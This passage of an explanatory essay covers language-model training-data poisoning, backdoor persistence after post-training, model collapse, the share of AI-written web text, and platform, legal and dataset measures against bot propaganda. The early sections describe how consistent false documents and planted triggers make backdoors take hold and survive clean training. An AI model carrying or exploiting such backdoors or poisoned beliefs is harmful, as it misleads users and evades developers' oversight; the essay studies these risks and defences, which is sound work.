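Consistent falsehoods may be easier for a model to learn than scattered errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on each problem once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. One model preferred the correct answer 59% of the time when the errors were random, but such preferences weakened or disappeared when the errors followed a learnable pattern. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that false facts take hold best when documents agree with one another and state the claim directly, and that a document's apparent credibility matters much less. A propaganda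 network that repeats the same story on many poor-looking sites meets both conditions.

Adding 250 articles to the training data is unlikely to change the general political slant of a model's answers, but it might well change its answers on an obscure subject, at least before later training. The experiment in which scripted Chinese news made a model's answers more favourable to Beijing used 6,400 articles, all near the end of training.

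Bad text with no particular message follows another pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the training text at random and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × (share of corrupted text)^*a*

Here *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results, and their values varied with model size and training length. This kind of damage depends on the attacker's share of the corpus, so a few hundred documents would have little effect.

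### Does later training remove the poison?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as showing that poisoned behaviour survives such training. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors that produce gibberish persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

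Later training often weakens a backdoor without removing it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports on triggers planted in models that carry out tasks for users. One trigger worked every time at first, but after the models were trained on clean examples it worked only 7% to 20% of the time, depending on the size of the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, did not reliably remove the backdoor behavior that remained.

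A model's broader tendencies may last longer than the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues studied. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), what models read about AI in early training affected their behavior, and the effect persisted through later training. Results for one kind of poisoning are therefore a poor guide to other kinds.

### Cases outside the laboratory

There appears to be no confirmed case of someone poisoning a commercial language model by putting text on the web for it to learn. The Pravda network's pages are in Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that they changed a model through training.

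Some apparent cases of training-data poisoning involve live search instead. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the title, that is far too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and outsiders can't inspect most companies' training data.

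### How model collapse works

Suppose a model learns from 100 posts, 99 about football and one about beekeeping. It writes 100 new posts with the same odds, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If that happens, the second model's training data contains nothing about beekeeping, and no later model can recover the subject. If the new batch includes two posts about beekeeping, the subject survives that round but could still be lost in any later one. After ten rounds, the chance that it has vanished is about 84%.

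Measurements such as people's heights lose their extremes in a similar way. If each model estimates a bell curve from *n* values drawn from the previous model's curve, using the standard maximum-likelihood method, the spread shrinks on average:

expected variance after *t* rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 100 values per round, the average variance after 100 rounds is 37% of the original. This loss comes from sampling error, and real models add other errors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the closest fit the model is capable of.

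Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 by showing that training models repeatedly on other models' output gradually removes rare cases and reduces variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the result depends on replacing the old data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises both papers and notes that replacing data and accumulating it can have sharply different results. In the example above, the beekeeping post would stay in the training data if every model also learned from the original 100 posts.

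Later work has added conditions to this reply. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2025 result that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers a proof for bell curves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replace real data. It adds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result, though 1% may not be enough for every model. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors in diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, still built up when 10% of each round's data were fresh and real.

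Researchers also mean different things by collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the common fear that a model will get worse each round until it is useless. Its own definition requires only that a model be significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet this definition and still be better than its predecessor, for instance because it is larger.

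Complete replacement is unrealistic for web text because Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so developers can keep using pages older than ChatGPT. They can also check synthetic text before using it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that adds new synthetic examples each round, has a strong model supply verified answers, and keeps all the earlier data. The risk is greater for recent subjects, which have no older text.

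### How much new text AI writes

Most estimates of the amount of AI text come from detectors that look for wording typical of language models. Researchers can run a detector on pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to measure how often it wrongly flags human writing. Measuring how much AI text it misses is harder, because people edit that text and models change.

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl from 2019 to 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) uses a sample of 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports the results of an analysis of articles by the marketing agency Graphite, and Graphite's *Five Percent* gives the error rates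 of three detectors. For social media, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for LinkedIn, and *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites one for Reddit.

| What the study counted | Share written or edited by AI | What is known about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlable pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected for false alarms and missed text |
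| English pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1% of pages from before ChatGPT flagged |
| Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | Same detector; only 10–15% of all pages carry a date |
| Online articles, blog posts and listicles, early 2026 | Near 50% (mainly AI-written) | 1.4% to 1.8% of human articles flagged |
| Long LinkedIn posts, 2026 | Over 40% | No error rate given for this estimate |
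| Reddit posts, January 2022 to July 2024 | About 2.5% | No error rate given for this estimate |

Much of the variation arises because some estimates cover only new pages, while others cover all pages, including a great deal of old text. But the 24% and 10% estimates both cover all pages in Common Crawl, and both teams used the same open detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes using a second detector and labelled test texts, while Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged.

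That correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With 10% of pages flagged and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the earlier formula for bot detectors gives a true share of 24% only if the detector caught about 39% of AI-written pages:

(10 − 1) / (39 − 1) ≈ 24%

Pew's detector agreed with a stronger commercial one on 96% of pages, although most of those pages were human-written. The teams also chose pages differently. For example, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text. A tenth to a quarter is therefore a reasonable range for the whole archive.

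Almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021 has been on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses. On the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia's, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected. A developer who prefers well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI text.

AI's share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before that. But Graphite found its share of new articles had stayed near half for more than a year. Both can be true, because AI pages accumulate even if their share of new pages stays constant. A 2022 Europol report had estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

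The growth of AI text does not yet seem to have made the web much less varied. infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026) summarises a study of websites up to mid-2025 that found no statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy or stylistic diversity had fallen. Training a model on today's web is therefore very different from training it only on another model's output.

### Where bot posts come in

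These figures don't show how much text comes from bots, because real people also have a reason to polish their LinkedIn posts with chatbots. Wu and colleagues analysed almost a million LinkedIn posts and found that the same author's posts drew more reactions and comments when they looked more AI-written, mostly because those posts were longer and had fewer links. The researchers excluded posts of fewer than 50 words because the detector needs longer text. A similar limit would exclude many bot posts on other platforms.

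A bot post written by a language model can contribute to both model collapse and poisoning, because it is synthetic text and can also spread a false claim. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), methods for preventing collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the text, or has reliable labels. None of these conditions holds for a covert bot's posts, because the operator hides where they came from.

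Bots also choose what to repeat. Suppose an operator adds 100 bot posts about football to the 100 posts in the earlier example. Beekeeping falls from 1% of the posts to 0.5%, and the chance that the next model's 100 posts leave it out rises from 37% to 61%:

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 finding that biased selection of this kind can speed up collapse. If a language model words each post differently, removing duplicates won't catch them, and the corpus will contain many documents that make the same claim. A model trained on that corpus is then more likely to learn the claim, even if it is false.

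Keeping old data protects better against model collapse than against poisoning. An archive from before ChatGPT preserves rare subjects and styles, but it contains nothing to contradict a false story about a later event.

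## What can be done at the platform, in the law and in the dataset

Governments can make fake accounts more expensive, platforms can find and remove them, and AI developers can keep propaganda out of training data. Few of these measures have good supporting evidence. The European Union has fined X partly for restricting researchers' access to data, but has not yet decided whether TikTok did enough about bots in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The United States has closed several offices that tracked foreign operations. One AI developer has deleted Russian propaganda from a model's training data, but has not measured whether this changed the model's answers.

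### Making accounts harder to buy

In April 2026 Britain passed a law against possessing or supplying SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that vendors use to receive verification codes. According to The Independent's *UK wages war on ‘sim farms’ in scam crackdown*, the penalties are unlimited fines in England and Wales and fines of £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the ban was due to start six months after the law passed. The law is too recent to show any effect on prices. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* guidance also covers legitimate uses, because some businesses have good reasons to run several SIM cards in one device.

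A recent Russian law prohibited people from registering accounts for others. The University of Cambridge reports that by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, but vendors in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. This suggests that a national ban can take one country's numbers off the market without ending sales of others. Such a ban helps most on apps that display the number, such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

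Governments can also require identification from anyone who buys a SIM card. Japan and Australia do, and verifications there are expensive, but SIM cards are too, so it is unclear how much the checks contribute to the price. Dishonest sellers can get around the checks, as police say a salesman in India did by activating numbers in his customers' names. The checks also link each phone number to a name, which is dangerous for people who post anonymously under governments that punish critics.

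### Proving that a user is a person

A personhood credential would let people prove they are real without giving their names. An issuer, such as a government office, checks someone once and puts a digital certificate on their phone. When that person joins a social network, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid certificate. It also sends a code that is always the same for that person on that network but different on every other site. The network can refuse a second account with the same code, but it doesn't learn who the person is and can't use the code to follow them elsewhere.

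An operator who wanted 1,000 accounts on one network would then need 1,000 willing people instead of 1,000 phone numbers at about ten cents each. Some people would sell or lend their credentials. A credential would not have stopped the volunteers who let campaigners automate their profiles in the 2017 British election. A credential also proves only that a person opened the account, so an AI could still write every post.

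The main objections are that the system would shut out people who can't get a certificate and that an issuer could refuse one to a critic. No major social network appears to require such certificates, so there is no evidence of how they would work at scale.

### X's country labels

In November 2025 X began showing which country or region an account is based in. It works this out mainly from the user's IP address and adds a warning if the user seems to be on a VPN, according to Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* (2025). Accounts with a government badge were exempt at launch. Axios reported that users in countries with limited freedom of speech can choose to show only their region.

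The labels quickly exposed some impostors. Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard had found popular accounts that posed as Americans interested in politics but were based in Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. Some were among the main sources of misleading claims, such as one that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a 2024 presidential debate. A second article in Fortune (2025) noted that no evidence linked the newly exposed accounts to foreign states.

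Some labels were also wrong. The American YouTuber Hank Green appeared to be based in Japan. Social Media Today reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an outdated method of estimating locations. X soon stopped showing where accounts had been created. Users have opened the feature more than 360 million times, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*. If 1% of those views showed the wrong country, people saw false labels more than 3.6 million times, and each label could make a real person look like a foreign agent.

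Professional operators can evade the labels, so the labels are most useful against careless impostors. Many of the vendors that the Cambridge team studied sell services for evading them. Alethea discounted the Turkish labels on Doppelgänger's amplifiers partly because such labels can be evaded.

### Finding accounts that act together

Language models can give every fake account its own writing style, so platforms need clues that don't depend on the text. One is behaviour that several accounts share. Suppose users of a network post links to 10,000 different articles in a week, and two of them each pick 20 at random. On average they would have 0.04 articles in common:

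20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04

If two accounts post the same 15 articles, each within seconds of each other, the same operator may well be running both. But real fans of a singer or members of a party often post the same links at the same time, and a platform that relied on this clue alone would suspend some of them. Shared devices or payment details make the case much stronger, and only the platform can see those.

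Platforms can act quickly once they have found a network, as X did with many of Doppelgänger's amplifiers.

### Publishing what platforms remove

Outsiders can judge a removed network only if the platform shares its posts. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns, according to DiResta, who worked there. One analysis covered the six networks whose data Twitter released before the 2022 US midterms. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes.

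Without those data, the public would have known only that Twitter had removed six foreign networks before an election. X published no such dataset when it announced the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in August 2026. But sharing data can expose ordinary users whom the platform suspended by mistake, and it shows operators which of their methods failed.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some of this openness. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that these companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the company can avoid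 a fine by agreeing to binding changes before the Commission's final decision.

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that one of the three grounds was X's blue checkmark, which any user could buy and which made impersonation scams easier. The others were an unreliable archive of advertisements and X's failure to give researchers access to public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the archive and the data access, and gave it six months to do so. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that a board of regulators had found the plan inadequate overall. An independent auditor will check X's progress, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to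 fix digital content violations* (2026).

Like X, Meta and TikTok have been accused of obstructing researchers. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made data so hard to request that researchers often got partial or unreliable results. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list of enforcement actions showed no fines against Meta or TikTok, only against X and two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress.

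The case most relevant to bots is still open. In December 2024 the Commission began investigating whether TikTok had managed the risks to Romania's presidential election, which a Romanian court had just annulled. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* says the case covers "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation" of TikTok's video recommendation system. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the pace "unacceptably slow" in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). In October the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reported. Romania held its new election in May 2025, so a decision can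 now affect only later elections.

X and Musk have appealed against the fine (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*). ADF International, a Christian legal group, argues that the law threatens free speech because the Commission defines the rules, investigates and imposes penalties "with no meaningful checks and balances". That overstates the case, because companies can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. Peers lists several that have, including Amazon, which won a temporary suspension of one duty before a higher court reversed that decision. The fine against X was also about transparency, not about leaving posts online. The objection is more convincing against the duty to reduce risks to public debate, which is vague enough that a cautious company might remove lawful posts to avoid trouble.

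In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of services under the strictest rules. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI must now consider how ChatGPT's answers could affect elections. This duty plausibly covers propaganda that ChatGPT finds on the live web. It is less clear whether regulators will apply the law to what a model learned in training.

### The closing of American offices and the censorship dispute

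The US State Department's Global Engagement Center tracked foreign propaganda and warned others about it. Congress let the center's legal authority expire in December 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February 2025.

Critics said such offices had helped censor Americans. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, claimed in 2026 that documents from the center proved it was "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research group that DiResta helped run.

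DiResta replied that the full documents show something much smaller. The center sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to the election, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform. The center did not ask for anything to be removed in any of the tips. The platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the partnership sent.

DiResta was defending her own work, but others can check her numbers because they come from documents that a congressional committee published three years earlier. They are good evidence against Rogers's specific claim. They don't settle whether officials should send such tips at all, since a company may feel pressure to act on a government's warning even when the government doesn't ask it to. The Supreme Court did not rule on that question in 2024, when it rejected a lawsuit about officials' contacts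 with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing. DiResta's figures also don't address critics' objection that the center gave a grant to the Global Disinformation Index, whose ratings discouraged advertisers from using some conservative news sites.

Rogers welcomed X's August 2026 announcement about Chinese accounts as a shift towards exposing propaganda. DiResta replied that Twitter and the Stanford researchers used to do that.

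### How one developer filtered Russian propaganda

When platforms and governments miss propaganda, AI developers can still remove it from their training data. For example, when the Latvian company Tilde built its multilingual model TildeOpen, it blocked propaganda sites and then deleted Russian text on geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues.

Bergmanis and colleagues chose the sites using public blocklists and their own review of the 300 most common web domains in each language. They describe blocking EU-sanctioned Russian outlets as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. Since March 2022 the EU has prohibited the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state outlets, and its General Court upheld the ban when RT France sued. Training a model may not count as distribution, but a European company has good reason to be careful.

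Software sorted the remaining Russian text by subject according to which words tend to appear together. The team deleted whole subjects because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people can say about LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects therefore mostly repeats views that the state permits. The team argues that writers in the other languages can express a range of opinions.

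The argument is strong for websites based in Russia. But people also write in Russian in Latvia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and exiled journalists publish in Russian from abroad because they can't do so at home. A filter that removes documents by subject deletes an exile's article against the war along with the propaganda for it. Bergmanis and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted documents were propaganda.

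The team kept 77.5 billion tokens of Russian text. If the deleted documents, about 5% of the total, were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens:

77.5 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 4.1

That is more than all the Macedonian text the team had collected (3.6 billion). Russian has enough text to absorb such a loss.

### Did the filtering change the model?

Nobody knows whether filtering TildeOpen's training text made the model less likely to repeat Russian propaganda. Training it took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, and the team did not have the resources to train a second model on unfiltered text for comparison. The team also did not test it for political bias, because suitable tests don't exist in most of its languages. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

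The filtering does not seem to have badly damaged TildeOpen's language skills. The model was 3.4% to 5.6% better than three similar models at predicting text in Slavic languages written in Cyrillic. But that group includes languages such as Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which the team did not filter by subject, so the result is only weak evidence about Russian.

Bergmanis and colleagues could run a cheaper test by training copies of a small existing model on filtered and unfiltered Russian text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese news, then asking both copies about the war. This would show whether deleting those subjects can change a model's answers, though not exactly what happened in TildeOpen.

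### Auditing and weighting sources

Before deleting anything, developers can check how much of their text comes from state media. Li and colleagues used a language model to find the websites of state outlets and then checked the addresses by hand. They compared the resulting 1,183 web addresses, from 173 countries, with those of pages in the FineWeb corpora. This comparison takes little computation, and anyone can reuse their published data. But the comparison misses copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state wording.

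An audit can also keep developers from removing useful text by mistake. State media supply 6.8% of the Māori pages and 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages in the corpus, all from editorially independent broadcasters. Removing all state media in those languages would delete these pages without removing any propaganda from government-controlled outlets. In Kazakh, by contrast, government-controlled outlets supply about two-thirds of the state media pages, or 3.6% of all Kazakh pages. Deleting them would remove government-controlled news but also some of the language's limited supply of well-edited text.

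Developers can instead give other sources more weight. TildeOpen's team repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times. Suppose controlled outlets supply 10% of the text in a language, and a developer repeats everything else 2.5 times. Their share falls to 4.3%:

10 / (10 + 90 × 2.5) = 0.043

Weighting discards no text, but the model still trains on every propaganda article. When Graf and colleagues planted comments in training data, the number of planted tokens seemed to matter more than their share of the data, so weighting may help less than the drop in propaganda's share suggests. Repeating text more than three or four times also makes a model more likely to memorise it.

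When a model searches for information as it answers, balancing propaganda from several governments doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. Li and colleagues tested models with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. The models gave more consistent answers across languages when they could draw on state media from all the countries claiming a territory than when each question drew on only one country's. But in that condition their answers also agreed least often with the reference answers, which came from Wikipedia.

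### Conventional bots and AI-run personas

An AI-run persona needs an account just as a simple bot does, so measures that make accounts expensive or short-lived help against both. Higher phone number prices mainly hurt sellers of cheap likes. An operator with a few hundred convincing personas would lose more when a platform closed an account, because each one has followers and weeks of conversations behind it. Personhood credentials would restrict both kinds of operator, as long as few people agreed to lend theirs.

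Platforms can catch both conventional bots and other coordinated accounts by looking for shared devices, payments and timing. Searching for repeated wording on a platform, or removing duplicates from a training corpus, works mainly against conventional bots. Researcher access and published takedown data help with both, because outsiders need to see the posts to find out whether real people read them.

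AI companies can ban operators who use their models to run fake personas, but not those who use open models. These bans also don't stop bots that repeat prepared text.

Blocking known propaganda sites does little against bots or fake accounts, because both post on sites such as Reddit that developers want to include in their training data. It works better against openly state-run outlets and networks like Pravda, whose web addresses developers can look up.
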